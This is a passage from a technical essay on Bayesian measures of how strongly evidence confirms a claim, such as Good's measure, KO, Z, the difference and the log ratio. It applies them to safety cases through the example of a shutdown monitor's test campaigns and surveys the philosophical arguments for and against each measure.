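Professional experience does not remove the conjunction fallacy. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us about Human Reasoning?* describes a 2018 study by Crupi and others in which 82 experienced specialists in internal medicine considered a man with chronic anaemia whose red blood cells were of normal size. Thalassaemia trait, an inherited condition, typically makes the cells small, and alcoholism typically makes them large. Either condition alone is therefore a poor explanation for his normal-sized cells, but together their effects could cancel out.

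These doctors correctly saw that the blood test supported the combination, but 68% ranked the combination as more probable than thalassaemia trait, 60% ranked it as more probable than alcoholism, and 49% made both errors.

The doctors could draw on their knowledge of how each condition affects blood cells, and the London students on their knowledge of other students. In the urn experiment, the contents of the urns fixed both likelihoods. An assessor of a new kind of system has no comparable source for P(E|¬C). The experiments suggest that people can weigh evidence sensibly when they know roughly what to expect under each hypothesis, but they give much less reason to trust anyone's guess at how many defects a test would miss.

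Some intuitions about evidence could still help with new systems. Adults and children as young as five tend to treat varied evidence as stronger than repetitive evidence. An assessor with that intuition might notice that a near-repeat of the monitor's first test campaign adds little.

People's ratings of support also sometimes depend on something besides the probabilities of the evidence and the hypothesis, according to *Determinants of confirmation* (Tentori, Crupi and Osherson, 2007). In *Second-order probability affects hypothesis confirmation*, the same researchers report that ratings are affected by second-order probability, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Good's measure and KO leave this out, so they give the same value whether the monitor's 0.20 comes from years of records or from a guess, though an assessor might reasonably rate the two cases differently.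 A direct rating of support and a value calculated from likelihoods are therefore not interchangeable, and a safety case should state which one it uses.

All these experiments tested people, so they don't directly support the procedure in which Barrett and colleagues replace the experts with language models. They do support asking human assessors about the evidence first and calculating any posterior from an explicit prior, rather than asking for the posterior directly. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise want assessors to state whether they are judging probability or support, and to apply Bayes' rule in cases like the medical test.

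## What other measures are there, and when do they rank evidence differently?

Good's measure and KO always rank evidence in the same order. Many other formulas also meet the sign condition for a confirmation measure, and some of them reverse that order. Each formula expresses a slightly different idea of what it means for evidence to support a claim.

### Differences and ratios

The difference measure, P(C|E) − P(C), is how much the evidence raises the probability of the claim. When the shutdown monitor passes its test campaign, the sceptic's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.35, a difference of 0.25.

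The log ratio, which Bloomfield and Rushby trace to Keynes in 1921, is based on how many times more probable the claim has become:

log [P(C|E) / P(C)]

By Bayes' theorem, the ratio in the brackets also equals P(E|C) / P(E). The log ratio is therefore large when the assessor thinks the evidence is likely if the claim is true but unlikely overall. The sceptic put the probability of a pass at 0.28 and the optimist put it at 0.90, so a pass has a much larger log ratio for the sceptic. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking assessors for both pairs of probabilities and telling them if the two results disagree.

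Two hypotheses that predict the evidence equally well always get the same log ratio, but the difference measure gives more support to the more probable one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) treats this as the main disagreement between difference and ratio measures. In the earlier example, a sound monitor and one with a hidden fault both pass with probability 0.98, but their priors are 0.5 and 0.08. The log ratio is 0.22 for both, while the difference is 0.33 for soundness and 0.05 for the hidden fault.

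Three other measures also depend on the probability of the evidence. Carnap's relevance measure is P(C and E) − P(C) × P(E), the probability that the claim and the evidence are both true minus what that probability would be if they were independent. It equals the difference measure multiplied by P(E).

The likelihood difference, P(E|C) − P(E|¬C), comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. For the monitor it is 0.98 − 0.20, or 0.78, so sound monitors pass 78 percentage points more often than defective ones. Like Good's measure, it does not use the claim's prior.

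David Christensen and James Joyce both proposed the measure P(C|E) − P(C|¬E) in 1999. It shows how much the assessor's confidence depends on the result, by comparing confidence after a pass with confidence after a failure. A pass raises the optimist's confidence from 0.90 to 0.98, but a failure would have cut it to 0.18. Their measure is therefore 0.79, while the difference measure is only 0.08. Christensen's *Measuring confirmation* recommends the Christensen-Joyce measure as a way of dealing with old evidence.

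### Measures scaled by the distance to certainty

A claim with a prior of 0.9 can gain at most 0.1 on the difference measure, even if the evidence proves it. Crupi and colleagues correct for this with Z, the measure that came closest to people's ratings in the urn experiment. Its formula depends on the direction of the change:

Z = [P(C|E) − P(C)] / [1 − P(C)] if the evidence supports the claim

Z = [P(C|E) − P(C)] / P(C) if the evidence counts against it

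For favourable evidence, Z is the share of the assessor's doubt that the evidence removes. A pass reduces the undecided assessor's doubt from 0.50 to 0.17, so Z is 0.66. Crupi and colleagues found that dividing the difference measure, Carnap's measure, the likelihood difference or the Christensen-Joyce measure by the value it would have if the evidence had proved the claim always gives this same formula. For unfavourable evidence, the formula for Z comes from dividing by the size of the value the measure would have if the evidence had refuted the claim.

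The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji's justification measure does something similar with the log ratio:

1 − log P(C|E) / log P(C)

This is the log ratio divided by its largest possible value for that prior. Shogenji wanted a measure that stays consistent when claims are combined. Suppose two independent claims each start at 0.5, and the evidence raises each to 0.83 while leaving them independent. The probability that both are true rises from 0.25 to 0.69. Shogenji's measure is 0.73 for each claim and for the two together. Z falls from 0.66 for each claim to 0.59 for both, while Good's measure rises from 6.9 decibans to 8.2. Z and Good's measure can therefore put a combined claim on the other side of a threshold from both of its parts.

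The table gives the value of a pass for the sceptic, the undecided assessor and the optimist. Logarithms are to base 10.

| Measure | Prior 0.1 | Prior 0.5 | Prior 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good's measure (decibans) | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| KO | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Likelihood difference | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Difference | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Log ratio | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Carnap's measure | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
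| Christensen-Joyce | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Z | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Shogenji's measure | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

All three assessors agree about the test, but most of the measures give them different values for the pass. The log ratio is largest for the sceptic, the difference for the undecided assessor, and Z for the optimist. A reviewer using Z would therefore conclude that a pass means more to someone who already trusts the monitor than to someone who doubts it, and a reviewer using the log ratio would conclude the opposite.

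### Evidence for the same claim

The choice of measure matters much less when one assessor compares different pieces of evidence for a single claim. The prior is then fixed, and six of the measures (the difference, the log ratio, Good's measure, KO, Z and Shogenji's measure) increase whenever the posterior does, so they rank the evidence in the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the principle that confirmation rises with the posterior, for a fixed prior, a cornerstone of probabilistic theories of confirmation. An engineer choosing between two proposed test campaigns for the monitor can ask which pass would be stronger evidence without first deciding among these six measures.

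Carnap's measure, the likelihood difference and the Christensen-Joyce measure do not follow the principle. Climenhaga (2012), in *A problem for the alternative difference measure of confirmation*, describes someone chasing a murderer who has a prior probability of 0.5 of having escaped through a forest. The probability that the murder weapon is in the forest is 0.7 if the murderer went that way and 0.001 otherwise. If the weapon is in the forest, it is equally likely to be in any of 100 equal sectors. The pursuer finds it in sector 12.

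The searcher could report that the weapon is in the forest or that it is in sector 12. Each report would raise the probability that the murderer went through the forest to 0.9986, and each has a likelihood ratio of 700. But the Christensen-Joyce measure is 0.77 for the forest report and only 0.50 for the sector 12 report, because learning that the weapon was not in sector 12 would hardly have mattered when it could have been in any of the other 99 sectors. The likelihood difference falls further, from 0.70 to 0.007. Climenhaga concludes that none of these measures captures a legitimate sense of confirmation.

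The same thing would happen if a test report included an irrelevant detail. Suppose the report gives the exact time of the monitor's pass, and that time had a 1% chance of occurring whether or not the monitor was sound. For the undecided assessor, the likelihood difference drops from 0.78 to 0.0078 and the Christensen-Joyce measure from 0.81 to 0.33. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise prefer measures that depend only on the prior and the posterior, because people can manipulate the others by adding irrelevant evidence.

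### Evidence for different claims

Even measures that depend only on the prior and the posterior can disagree when the claims have different priors. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a plant's relief valve works, and a test then gives a likelihood ratio of 100 in its favour. The assessor is also undecided, at 50%, about whether the alarm is loud enough, and a quick check gives a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour. The likelihood ratio ranks the valve test as stronger evidence, but the difference between posterior and prior ranks the alarm check as stronger, because the check raises the probability from 50% to about 67% while the test raises it only from 99% to about 99.99%.

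The table also compares the monitor's pass, at a prior of 0.5, with a trial of a new gas detector. The assessor gives the detector a 10% chance of meeting its specification, and the trial has a likelihood ratio of 10.

| | Valve | Alarm | Monitor | Gas detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 100 | 2 | 4.9 | 10 |
| Prior | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Posterior | 0.9999 | 0.667 | 0.831 | 0.526 |
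| Good's measure (decibans) | 20.0 | 3.0 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| KO | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Z | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Shogenji's measure | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Difference | 0.010 | 0.167 | 0.331 | 0.426 |
| Log ratio | 0.004 | 0.125 | 0.220 | 0.721 |

Good's measure, KO and Z all show far more support for the valve claim than for the alarm claim. The difference and the log ratio show more for the alarm claim, because the valve claim's probability was already close to 1. The valve test cut the assessor's doubt from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. That is a large improvement for anyone worried about the valve failing, but it raised the probability of the claim by only about one percentage point.

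The evidence for the gas detector is stronger than the evidence for the monitor on Good's measure, KO, the difference and the log ratio, but Z is higher for the monitor. The monitor's pass removed 66% of the doubt about it, while the trial removed only 47% of the doubt about the detector. This is because the doubt about the detector started at 0.90, and an assessor who starts with that much doubt needs much stronger evidence to remove the same share.

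A table of likelihood ratios and priors isn't enough to calculate the three measures that Climenhaga criticises, since they also depend on how probable the evidence was. Crupi and colleagues constructed four cases that include this information, and showed that eight measures from the literature put them in eight different orders. Every case comes first on at least one measure:

| Prior | Posterior | P(E) | Measures on which the case ranks first |
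|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.03 | Log ratio, Good's measure, KO |
| 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.01 | Difference |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.65 | Carnap's measure, Christensen-Joyce |
| 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.52 | Likelihood difference, Z |

### Do the measures agree when the evidence is strong?

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation measures can rank cases differently, but they think this matters little in practice because assurance usually requires strong evidence and the measures "are likely to concur on this". The relief valve is a counterexample. A likelihood ratio of 100 is strong by most standards, but there it still ranks below a ratio of 2 by the difference and the log ratio.

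Strong evidence can also produce disagreement when a claim starts out very improbable. The table shows a likelihood ratio of 100 at three priors:

| Prior | Posterior | Good's measure (decibans) | Difference | Log ratio | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.091 | 20.0 | 0.090 | 1.96 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.990 | 20.0 | 0.490 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 20.0 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.99 |

At a prior of 0.5, every measure in the table except Good's is close to the highest value it can reach at that prior, and Good's is high enough that few people would call the evidence weak. At 0.001, the log ratio is very high, but Z is low because the claim is still probably false. At 0.99, the log ratio is negligible and Z is nearly 1.

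The remark therefore holds for evidence of any strength about a single claim, provided the assessor avoids the three measures that depend on P(E). It also holds roughly for different claims if they all start near even odds. It fails when the priors are far apart, and stronger evidence does not fix this, because even conclusive evidence cannot raise the difference between posterior and prior above 1 − P(C).

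This matters for the threshold that Bloomfield and Rushby want evidence to cross. Suppose a reviewer sets the threshold using a claim at even odds and requires a likelihood ratio of 19, which would raise the claim's probability to 0.95. That corresponds to a difference of 0.45, a log ratio of 0.28 or a Z of 0.9. If the reviewer applies these thresholds to a claim with a prior of 0.6, even proof would not meet the ones for the difference and the log ratio. Meeting the Z threshold requires a likelihood ratio of about 10 at a prior of 0.99, but about 91 at a prior of 0.1.

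Safety claims often start out probable, since engineers seldom bring a system to its final tests unless they expect it to pass. The expert in Bishop and colleagues' example was 99% sure of a bound on the failure rate before testing began. Priors also rise as evidence accumulates. If the monitor passes three independent campaigns with the same likelihoods, the undecided assessor's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.83, 0.96 and then 0.99. Good's measure is 6.9 decibans for each pass. The difference between posterior and prior shrinks from 0.33 to 0.13 and 0.03, while Z grows from 0.66 to 0.76 and 0.79. The three results distinguish a sound monitor from a defective one equally well, but a reviewer could conclude that the last was the least valuable if they used the difference, or the most valuable if they used Z.

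Another reason Bloomfield and Rushby give for considering several measures is that each requires assessors to make different judgements. This benefit holds even when the measures disagree.

### Arguments that hold on some measures and fail on others

Philosophers have had the same trouble when using confirmation measures in their own arguments. Suppose someone adds an irrelevant claim to the claim that the monitor is sound, giving "the monitor is sound, and a coin tossed in another town landed heads". A pass raises the probability of this combined claim from 0.25 to 0.42 and so confirms it, which seems odd. Clark Glymour complained that a theory of this kind would let a physics experiment confirm the combined claim that quantum mechanics is true and a church's president is infallible.

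The philosopher John Earman replied that this is tolerable as long as the padded claim receives less support than the original. Whether it does depends on the measure:

| Measure | Support for "the monitor is sound" | Support for the padded claim |
|---|---|---|
| Good's measure (decibans) | 6.9 | 3.3 |
| Difference | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Z | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Log ratio | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Earman's reply works for Good's measure, the difference and Z, but fails for the log ratio, because the coin does not change how probable a pass is given the claim. Anyone who relies on the reply also needs an argument against the log ratio.

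Fitelson (1999), in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation*, found that seven well-known arguments about confirmation depend on which measure is used, which he called the problem of measure sensitivity. The arguments rest on an unstated assumption that some measures are better than others, and many of them need the difference measure. Fitelson thought there were compelling reasons to prefer the difference measure to the log ratio, but he found no compelling reasons in the literature to prefer it to Good's measure.

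Philosophers could still adopt the difference measure and keep all the arguments considered so far. Brössel's *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux* considers more measures and two further arguments, and shows that no single measure makes all four of the arguments it examines valid. These arguments concern irrelevant additions, the ravens, the relation between confirmation and logic, and the assessment of theories. Philosophers therefore cannot choose a measure by requiring it to preserve all four.

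Brössel also points out that a measure can pass a test for favourable evidence and fail the matching test for unfavourable evidence. If the monitor fails its campaign, Good's measure is −16.0 decibans for the original claim and −14.3 for the padded one, so on that measure the failure counts less heavily against the padded claim. Z is −0.95 for both claims.

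## What speaks for measures based on the likelihood ratio?

Some philosophers have proposed conditions that any good confirmation measure should meet, rather than asking which measure preserves their favourite arguments. They argue that the likelihood ratio meets these conditions and that most of its rivals don't. Any support these arguments provide extends to Good's measure and KO, which rank evidence in the same order as the likelihood ratio. Some users outside philosophy also favour the likelihood ratio. Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues (2021), writing about evidence in court in *The Bayes’ factor*, call it the best measure of the evidence's value.

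### Independent evidence

Suppose the sceptic, whose prior is 0.1, sees the shutdown monitor pass two test campaigns. The results are independent if the monitor is sound, and also if it has a blind spot. The first pass therefore doesn't change the likelihoods of the second, which are 0.98 if the monitor is sound and 0.20 if it has a blind spot. It seems natural to conclude that the second pass supports the claim exactly as much as it would have alone.

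In *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications* (2001), Fitelson used constraints on independent evidence, partly inspired by Peirce, to argue that only a very small class of measures is acceptable. The table shows the values the measures assign to the sceptic's two passes.

| Measure | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Good's measure (decibans) | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| KO | 0.66 | 0.66 |
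| Likelihood difference | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Difference | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Log ratio | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Carnap's measure | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Christensen-Joyce | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Z | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Shogenji's measure | 0.55 | 0.69 |

The first three measures use only the likelihoods, which the first pass did not change. The others also depend on the sceptic's confidence before the second pass, which the first pass had raised from 0.10 to 0.35. On the difference measure, the second pass supports the claim more than the first did for the sceptic, but less than the first did for the undecided assessor.

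The likelihood difference passes this test. Ruling it out requires the separate principle that support for a single claim rises with the claim's posterior probability. The likelihood difference violates this principle when a report includes irrelevant detail.

A critic can reply that the argument nearly assumes its conclusion. A sceptic who has seen one pass is in the same position as a newcomer whose prior is 0.35. Requiring the second pass to give the same support as the first therefore means requiring that support not depend on the prior, at least in cases like this. Someone who thinks of support as a rise in probability doesn't accept that requirement. They can agree that the campaigns are independent and still say that the second gave the sceptic's belief more support, since the sceptic's confidence rose by 25 percentage points after the first and 37 after the second.

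Fitelson's argument needs lines of evidence that are probabilistically independent given the hypothesis. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* distinguishes these from lines of evidence that rest on different materials or assumptions, which may be all that separate test teams provide. In the earlier example where some blind spots were large and others small, a second team's pass added 4.3 decibans instead of 6.9. The figure was lower because the two teams' results were not independent given the hypothesis, not because the measure is flawed.

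### Symmetry

Eells and Fitelson (2002), in *Symmetries and Asymmetries in Evidential Support*, tried to narrow the field with three simple questions:

- Does a result support a claim exactly as much as the absence of that result would count against it?
- Does a result support a claim exactly as much as the claim supports the result?
- Does a result support a claim exactly as much as it counts against the counterclaim?

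They answer no to the first two and, more cautiously, yes to the third.

Their main example is a card drawn at random from a standard deck. Learning that it is the seven of spades proves that it is black. Learning that it is not the seven of spades is almost no evidence about its colour, since the probability that it is black falls only from 1/2 to 25/51. So a result and its absence need not count equally. Support can also differ between the two directions, since learning that the card is black is poor evidence that it is the seven of spades. Eells and Fitelson add that the examples do not depend on certainty, because they work just as well if a reliable but fallible assistant reports the card.

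Similar cases are common in safety evidence. Finding that a monitor misses a particular hazardous state proves that it has a blind spot, but knowing only that it has a blind spot somewhere does little to show that it misses that state. One more uneventful day at a plant with a long good record adds very little to the case for its safety, while a serious accident could destroy it.

The monitor's campaign shows which measures agree with these answers. The table uses the undecided assessor, with a prior of 0.5.

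| Measure | Pass, for the claim | Pass, for the counterclaim | Failure, for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good's measure (decibans) | 6.9 | −6.9 | −16.0 |
| KO | 0.66 | −0.66 | −0.95 |
| Difference | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.48 |
| Z | 0.66 | −0.66 | −0.95 |
| Log ratio | 0.22 | −0.47 | −1.31 |
| Shogenji's measure | 0.73 | −1.56 | −4.36 |
| Likelihood difference | 0.78 | −0.78 | −0.78 |
| Christensen-Joyce | 0.81 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
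| Carnap's measure | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

On the last three measures, a failure counts against the claim exactly as much as a pass counts for it. This follows mathematically for any test, however much its error rates differ. It is hard to accept for the monitor, where a pass multiplies the odds by 4.9 and a failure divides them by 40. Eells and Fitelson reject all three measures for this reason.

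They reject the log ratio because of the second question. Learning that a card is the seven of spades doubles the probability that it is black, from 1/2 to 1, and learning that it is black doubles the probability that it is the seven of spades, from 1/52 to 1/26. The log ratio is therefore the same in both directions. On Good's measure, the card's being the seven of spades gives infinite support to its being black, while its being black supports its being the seven of spades by 3.1 decibans.

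Of the five measures Eells and Fitelson compare, only the difference and Good's likelihood-ratio measure give the right answer to every question. Z, which was not among the five, does too. The argument therefore does not favour the likelihood ratio over the difference.

The third answer has the weakest support. Eells and Fitelson reason that there is "only so much credence to pass around", so whatever confidence the claim gains, the counterclaim must lose. They say they have no definitive argument for it, but they find it appealing and could not think of a counterexample. Kemeny and Oppenheim had made it one of their twelve conditions for similar reasons.

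The reasoning suits the difference measure best, because it treats what the claim gains and the counterclaim loses as amounts of probability. When the relief valve passed its test, the claim's probability rose by about one percentage point and the counterclaim's fell by the same amount. Proportionally, though, the claim became only 1% more probable, while the counterclaim's probability fell to a hundredth of what it had been. Anyone who cares about proportions could therefore deny that the two changes are equal. But the card example would still count against the log ratio, and Eells and Fitelson point out that they can exclude the log ratio, Carnap's measure and the Christensen-Joyce measure without relying on the third answer.

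### Evidence that proves the claim

Inductive logic is often presented as extending deductive logic to cases where evidence supports a conclusion only partially. On this view, evidence that entails a claim should receive the highest possible score, and evidence that entails the counterclaim should receive the lowest. These scores should not depend on the prior, because an argument's validity does not depend on how probable its conclusion seemed beforehand.

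Suppose engineers devise a campaign that no defective monitor could pass. A pass would then prove the claim. For every assessor, Good's measure would be infinite, and KO, Z and Shogenji's measure would all be 1. By the difference and the log ratio, however, the same proof would be much weaker for the optimist, who already expected it to succeed. The difference would be 0.90 for the sceptic and 0.10 for the optimist, and the log ratio would be 1.00 and 0.05.

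The likelihood difference can also be low for evidence that proves a hypothesis. Learning that a card is the seven of spades proves that it is black, but a black card has only a 1 in 26 chance of being the seven of spades, so the likelihood difference is just 0.04.

Test results hardly ever prove a safety claim, so the other half of the condition, which concerns refutation, matters more in practice. A single confirmed miss refutes the claim that the monitor detects every hazardous state. The difference measure is then −0.10 for the sceptic and −0.90 for the optimist, although the miss refutes the claim just as completely for both. The log ratio handles refutation correctly, since it goes to negative infinity whatever the prior.

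The obvious objection to the entailment condition is that proving an almost certain claim barely raises its probability. Glass and McCartney (2015), in *A New argument for the Likelihood Ratio Measure of Confirmation*, take this objection seriously even though they defend the likelihood ratio. They think the condition is suitable if confirmation generalises logical entailment. But they are not sure it must hold if confirmation means how much the evidence raises a claim's probability, so they leave it out of their own argument.

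### Zalabardo's three conditions

In 2009, the philosopher José Zalabardo argued for the likelihood ratio by eliminating three competitors, each with a different condition.

His first condition comes from two cases by George Schlesinger. In the first, an aircraft has a one in a billion chance of crashing on a given flight, until an inspection reveals a structural flaw that raises the chance to 1 in 100. In the second, soldiers about to land gliders behind enemy lines have a 26% chance of dying, which bad weather raises to 27%. Schlesinger and Zalabardo think that the inspection supports the prediction of a crash far more than the weather supports the prediction of a death. But the difference measure is about 0.01 in both cases, and very slightly lower for the aircraft. The likelihood ratio is about 10 million for the aircraft and 1.05 for the gliders.

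The second condition is that, for a single claim, the evidence that gives the higher posterior gives more support. This excludes the likelihood difference.

The third condition concerns false positives. Most people with asthma wheeze, and most have a dry cough. Few people without asthma wheeze, but many have a dry cough, so wheezing is the better evidence for asthma. Zalabardo extends this to different diseases. Suppose that weight loss is as common among people with lung cancer as wheezing is among people with asthma, but produces more false positives. Then wheezing supports asthma more than weight loss supports lung cancer, whatever the priors of the two diseases. The log ratio can violate this condition, so the likelihood ratio is the only one of the four measures not ruled out.

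Glass and McCartney noticed that the first and third conditions pull in different directions. They compare two hypotheses, each of which gives its evidence a likelihood of 0.95:

| | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false | 1/40 | 1/30 |
| Posterior | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Posterior divided by prior | 1.5 | 7.6 |
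| Likelihood ratio | 38 | 28.5 |

Under the third condition, the first hypothesis gets more support because its evidence has fewer false positives. But the aircraft case seemed convincing because the probability of a crash had risen by a large factor, and by that standard the second hypothesis gets more support.

To avoid the conflict, Glass and McCartney apply the third condition only when the same evidence bears on two hypotheses. Under this restricted condition, evidence that is equally probable under both hypotheses supports the first more if it is less probable when the first is false than when the second is false. This follows from the weak likelihood principle, which James Joyce considers essential to any Bayesian account of evidence. The restriction removes the conflict because evidence that is equally probable under two hypotheses always raises their probabilities by the same factor.

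In the earlier example with hidden faults, a pass is equally probable whether the monitor is sound or has a hidden fault. But a pass has probability 0.20 if the monitor is not sound and 0.56 if it has no hidden fault, so by the new condition the pass supports soundness more than it supports a hidden fault. Good's measure gives the same ordering. The log ratio is the same for both hypotheses, so the condition excludes it.

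Glass and McCartney also use this condition against Z. When the monitor passes, Z is 0.66 for soundness and 0.06 for a hidden fault. When it fails, Z is −0.95 for both, although Good's measure still differs, at −16.0 and −13.5 decibans. Glass and McCartney find it strange that false positives should affect Z only when the evidence is favourable. Z also ranks the aircraft below the gliders. They acknowledge that Z meets some other symmetry conditions that the likelihood ratio fails, but don't think this rules out the likelihood ratio.

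Likelihoodists would reject the new condition. Some Bayesians could reject it too, since Steel found no compelling argument on either side.

### Roche's replies

William Roche answers both arguments in *Confirmation, increase in probability, and partial discrimination*. Roche changes the aircraft example so that it supports the difference measure instead. The inspection still raises the probability of a crash from one in a billion to 1 in 100. In the new comparison case, extremely dangerous weather raises a soldier's probability of dying on a mission from 1 in 100 to 99 in 100. Intuitively, the weather is much stronger evidence for the soldier's death than the flaw is for the crash. The difference measure fits this intuition, at 0.98 for the soldier and 0.01 for the aircraft, while the likelihood ratio is only 9,801 for the soldier and about 10 million for the aircraft.

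A person might react to the soldier partly because the posterior is 99%, and confirmation measures should prevent us from confusing the posterior with the strength of the evidence. But Schlesinger's original pair is open to the same suspicion, because a newly discovered 1 in 100 chance of a crash is alarming for reasons besides the strength of the evidence. It seems unwise to rely much on either pair.

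Roche also gives a case against Zalabardo's third condition. It compares two hypotheses, each of which would make its evidence certain if true. The false-positive rates are 5 and 10 in a million, so the likelihood ratios are 200,000 and 100,000. The first hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.99 and the second with about 0.05, and both end up almost certain. The third condition implies that the first hypothesis gets more support, although its probability could barely rise.

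Roche thinks the likelihood ratio measures what he calls partial discrimination, rather than increase in probability. Ideally, a test for a disease would be positive for everyone with the disease and nobody without it. If that is impossible, a test that catches every case and has a 5% false-positive rate is better than one that catches every case and has a 10% rate. The first test is better even if it is for a common disease and the second is for a rare one, where a positive result would raise the probability of disease more. The likelihood ratio expresses how close a result comes to separating the hypothesis from its negation, and Zalabardo's third condition makes sense for a measure of that kind. Roche sees no need to choose between this sense of confirmation and increase in probability.

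A test campaign for a safety monitor fits his description well. The engineers who design the campaign want sound monitors to pass and defective ones to fail, and they can compare its error rates with another campaign's without asking how much anyone trusts the monitor.

In *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure*, Roche first finds a small mistake in Glass and McCartney's work. If a result is impossible under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is zero for both, whatever the false-positive rates, so the likelihood ratio measure does not meet their new condition. Restricting the condition to results with a likelihood above zero fixes this, though Roche notes that some might call the restriction ad hoc.

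His larger objection is that they say confirmation is about increase in probability without saying how to measure the increase. One could start from the prior, or from the probability that the claim would have if the evidence had not occurred. One could then count the distance in absolute terms or as a share of the distance to certainty. Roche gives a counterexample to the likelihood ratio for each combination:

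- **Absolute distance from the prior.** Proving a claim that started at 0.01 should count for more than proving one that started at 0.99, but the likelihood ratio is infinite for both.
- **Absolute distance from P(C|¬E).** The same happens if 0.01 and 0.99 are the probabilities that the claims would have without the evidence.
- **Relative distance from the prior.** A rise from 0.01 to 0.99 nearly proves a claim, while a rise from 0.0000004 to 0.01 leaves it very improbable. The likelihood ratio is 9,801 for the first and more than 20,000 for the second.
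- **Relative distance from P(C|¬E).** Two claims each have a probability of 0.99 with the evidence and 0.01 without it, so they should get equal support. But if their priors are 0.02 and 0.03, the likelihood ratios are about 4,850 and 3,200.

The first two counterexamples involve proof, which safety assessors rarely have. But the likelihood ratio also differs from absolute distance in ordinary cases, such as the relief valve test and the alarm check.

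Roche allows that there may be a fifth reading on which the likelihood ratio succeeds. One candidate is the factor by which the odds rise, which is the likelihood ratio itself. Fitelson notes in *Putting the Irrelevance Back Into the Problem of Irrelevant Conjunction* (2002) that this factor can be calculated from the prior and posterior alone, so it also measures how far evidence raises probability. Partial discrimination and increase in odds are therefore two descriptions of the same quantity. But calling it an increase gives no reason to count increases in odds instead of increases in probability.

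### Choosing between Good's measure and KO

Everything so far supports Good's measure and KO equally. The choice between them matters only if we care about the differences between scores as well as their order. Statisticians call Celsius an interval scale because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Finishing positions in a race do not form an interval scale, because the gap between first and second may be much larger than the gap between second and third.

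The argument for Good's measure rests on a requirement that Good also made, that a given piece of independent evidence should always raise the score by the same amount. If support depends only on the likelihood ratio, and f is the function that turns the ratio into a score, this means that

f(a × b) − f(a) = f(b)

for any ratios a and b. The only smooth functions that satisfy this equation are multiples of the logarithm.

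KO fails the test. Suppose engineers can raise the likelihood ratio of one test from 2 to 4, or of another from 50 to 100. Either improvement doubles an assessor's odds after a favourable result and adds 3.0 decibans, but KO rises by 0.27 for the first test and by 0.02 for the second. A manager who chose improvements by their gain in KO would put nearly all the effort into weak tests.

Differences between KO values have a meaning for someone who starts at a probability of 0.5. KO is twice that person's shift in probability, so a KO gain of 0.27 means they end up about 13 percentage points more confident. But a KO interval doesn't have the same meaning for every assessor, whereas a deciban multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor.

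The scale argument is also weaker against the other measures than it might seem. The difference measure adds up too, if the assessor calculates the value of each result after taking the previous ones into account. The sceptic's two passes contribute 0.25 and 0.37, which add up to the total rise from 0.10 to 0.73, apart from rounding. To exclude the difference measure, one has to insist that the two passes contribute equally. That is the argument from independent evidence again, and the same reply applies.

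KO has uneven intervals but fixed upper and lower limits, so a reader who has never heard of decibans can see that 0.95 is close to the maximum. KO also avoids dividing by zero when the evidence is impossible under the counterclaim, an advantage Glass and McCartney mention.

The bounded scale may also discourage false precision. Suppose that a sound system passes a test with probability 0.98, and that experts cannot say whether a defective one passes once in 1,000 attempts or once in 10,000. Good's measure is 29.9 decibans on the first figure and 39.9 on the second. KO is about 0.998 on the first and 0.9998 on the second, so it hardly depends on which figure the experts guess. This helps if they have little evidence for the guess, but it is harmful if the figure is sound, because an assessor with a very low prior needs to know which of the two is right.

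### Premises a critic can reject

Two of the premises are very hard to deny. A result and its absence may differ in strength as evidence, as the seven of spades example shows, and support for a single claim rises with the claim's posterior probability. Together these premises exclude Carnap's measure, the likelihood difference and the Christensen-Joyce measure, at least as general measures of support. They do not exclude the difference, the log ratio, Z or Shogenji's measure.

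A defender of the log ratio must accept that the seven of spades supports "black" no more than "black" supports "the seven of spades". This is awkward but not contradictory, since each doubles the other's probability. The defender can reject Glass and McCartney's condition by arguing that a hypothesis should be credited only for how well it predicts the evidence.

The case against the difference measure is easier to reject. A defender of the measure can hold that support is the number of percentage points by which an assessor's confidence rises. It follows that independent results need not count equally at every stage, that proof does not always deserve the highest score, and that the flaw in the aircraft was not much stronger evidence than the weather. Defenders of Z can likewise hold that support is the share of doubt removed, and deny that this share must be the same for a second pass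 as for the first.

The premises that favour the likelihood ratio are much harder to reject when people with different priors have to use the same assessment. A manufacturer, a plant owner and a regulator may disagree about the monitor before they see any tests. If the safety case gives the pass a weight of 6.9 decibans, and they accept the two likelihoods behind it, each can add that weight to their own prior log odds. If the safety case instead reports that the pass raises the probability by 0.33, that figure is correct for a reader who began at 0.5, but not for one who began at 0.1 or 0.9.

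## What speaks for the rival measures, or for using several?

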